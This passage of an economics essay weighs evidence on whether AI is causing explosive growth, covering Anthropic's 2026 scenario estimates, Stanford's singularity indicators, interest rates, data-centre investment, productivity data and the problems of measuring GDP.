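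In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops and sells AI models, published a much wider range of estimates in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper models an economy in which AI takes over or assists with a growing share of cognitive tasks. In the modest scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

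Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions, and they give no probabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people taking the extreme scenario seriously, so the 15% is best read as the result of assumptions about how quickly AI improves and spreads. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that workers who lose their income would buy less, which could reduce growth, and the model leaves this out. But the model also has no rapid progress in robotics and only a weak link from automated research to further automation, so growth could also be faster.

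The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do certain tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. In the model, the median answers raise GDP by about 8% by 2030, or roughly two percentage points a year. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4%, the same as recent growth. The two surveys had different respondents, but the gap suggests that forecasts depend a lot on whether people start from past growth or from what AI can do.

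Even 15% annual growth falls far short of the pattern in Robin Hanson's growth modes. It is about six times the recent American rate and would double output in five years. A hundredfold rise in the growth rate would double output every three and a half months. If the United States grew 15% a year and the rest of the world 3%, gross world product would grow about 6%.

In the extreme scenario, growth of 15% might not last long either, unless machines later took over physical work. Under the weak-links formula, with this model's elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would only about double output, even if every displaced worker did another job equally well.

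### Nordhaus's tests in 2026

Most of Nordhaus's tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* were negative, but they used data up to about 2014, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests (productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software in capital) and adds others, for a total of twelve indicators. The ratings below are from 1 July 2026.

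| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; two measures of labour-free production |

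The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Its researchers rate each indicator by simulating how it might have moved if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. A reading in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. Six of the twelve indicators fall into these categories, while chance alone would put two or three there.

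Six is more than chance would suggest, but this method also counts trends that are much older than today's AI. Both indicators rated strong continue a long rise that has not sped up. The indicators that measure growth itself are all neutral.

The measures of labour-free production are the most relevant to machines that build machines. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through the supply chain to find how much pays for capital and how much for labour. If capital's share were 100%, no one along the chain would be doing paid work. Capital's share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century.

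Capital's share of income could rise substantially without explosive growth. If progress is rapid, the economists in Karger's survey expect labour's share to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, with growth of 3.5%. Labour's share also falls to 45% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but with growth of 15%, so a fall to that level would be consistent with either growth rate.

### What interest rates imply

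Interest rates are one indicator of how much growth investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer them higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simple formula Hanson used, the real rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth in consumption per person.

Suppose investors were certain that consumption would grow 2% a year for five years and then 15% a year for another five. By this formula, the ten-year real rate would be about six percentage points higher than with steady 2% growth. If they thought the faster growth had only a one-in-ten chance, the rate would rise by half a point, because a bond is worth most to people in the futures where they stay poorer.

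The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses yields on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds as an indicator of expected growth. It rated the indicator neutral in an earlier edition and mild in July, when yields were high but not clearly outside their historical range. Investors as a group are therefore not confident that growth will be very fast within a decade, though many could still think it possible. A rise of half a percentage point would be hard to attribute to AI, because government borrowing, inflation and the data-centre boom can all push rates up.

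### Output and productivity so far

AI has affected output mainly through spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect with the Federal Reserve staff's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of American GDP, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Three-quarters of it went on imports, which add to output in the countries that make them. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP.

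Other estimates differ mostly because they treat imports differently. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports claims that AI investment accounted for 92% or 39% of American growth in 2025, as well as newer calculations that put its direct contribution as low as zero. Chips count toward GWP wherever they are made. The extra spending is about $400 billion a year, or about 0.3% of world output, and some of it has probably replaced other investment.

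A building boom can raise output for a few years without changing how fast the economy can grow, which depends more on productivity. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He believes firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in reorganising work, as his J-curve theory predicts. However, his lab's tracker still rates productivity growth as neutral, and he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

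Output per hour can rise without better technology if firms use their workers and machines more intensively. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity (TFP) adjusted for this more intensive use grew only 0.07%. One year of such data is very noisy, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion with other evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

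These data fit both a future in which AI has modest effects and the early years of a much larger change. In Anthropic's model, the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

### How long a fast sector can stay hidden

A fast-growing sector adds little to total growth while it is small. The next table assumes that a sector starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year and relative prices stay the same.

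| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |

The sector adds five percentage points to growth once it makes up just over 5% of output, which takes about two and a half years. If it started at 0.1%, reaching that share would take six years. In the first year it adds only one point, which could easily happen in an ordinary good year. Three years later, total output is growing by almost 10% a year, and three years after that by 37%.

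AI was close to this starting point in 2025. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey value American AI production that year at about $250 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, in a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), they estimate that spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If the whole sector grew at that rate, it added about half a percent of GDP in 2025. McKelvey's work appeared through the Bank of Canada, and Korinek has ties to Anthropic.

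Even if a sector's output doubled every year, falling prices could keep it from speeding up total growth, as happened with computers. If the sector made up 1% of spending and its prices halved each year as its output doubled, its share would stay at 1%. It would then add about one percentage point to total growth each year, however much it produced.

### What GDP can miss

In a 2026 essay, Trammell argues that real GDP growth can understate the benefits of new goods, because it weights each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and food output grows 3% a year. Someone then invents a new kind of entertainment, and people choose to spend half their income on it. If the quantity of entertainment stays constant, measured growth falls to 1.5%, even though people are better off for having the choice.

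The goods that raise GDP growth most tend to be in the middle of their development. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* explains that new goods grow quickly but have a tiny share of spending, while old ones have a large share but hardly grow. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could make people enormously more prosperous without GDP exploding, or that GDP could explode without such a gain in prosperity.

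Rapidly falling prices also make AI's measured contribution to growth depend heavily on which year's prices are used. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI production, adjusted for quality, grew 27-fold in 2025. If the sector's spending grew as fast as computing costs, it made up about 0.35% of GDP in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. With those shares, the 27-fold rise would add about nine percentage points to American growth at 2024 prices, but less than one at 2025 prices, which would be about nine-tenths lower.

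Official statistics show far less than nine points. They do not adjust AI for quality in this way, and when a firm uses AI to make something else, GDP counts only the value of the final product. Neither figure is simply correct, because there is no single correct price for something that became so much cheaper within a year.

Hanson's doubling times are for gross world product, which could grow much more slowly than the number of machines. If so, physical quantities such as energy use and the number of robots would be better signs of a transition to a new growth mode. In July 2026, American energy use was still growing at about its historical average rate, and electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual.
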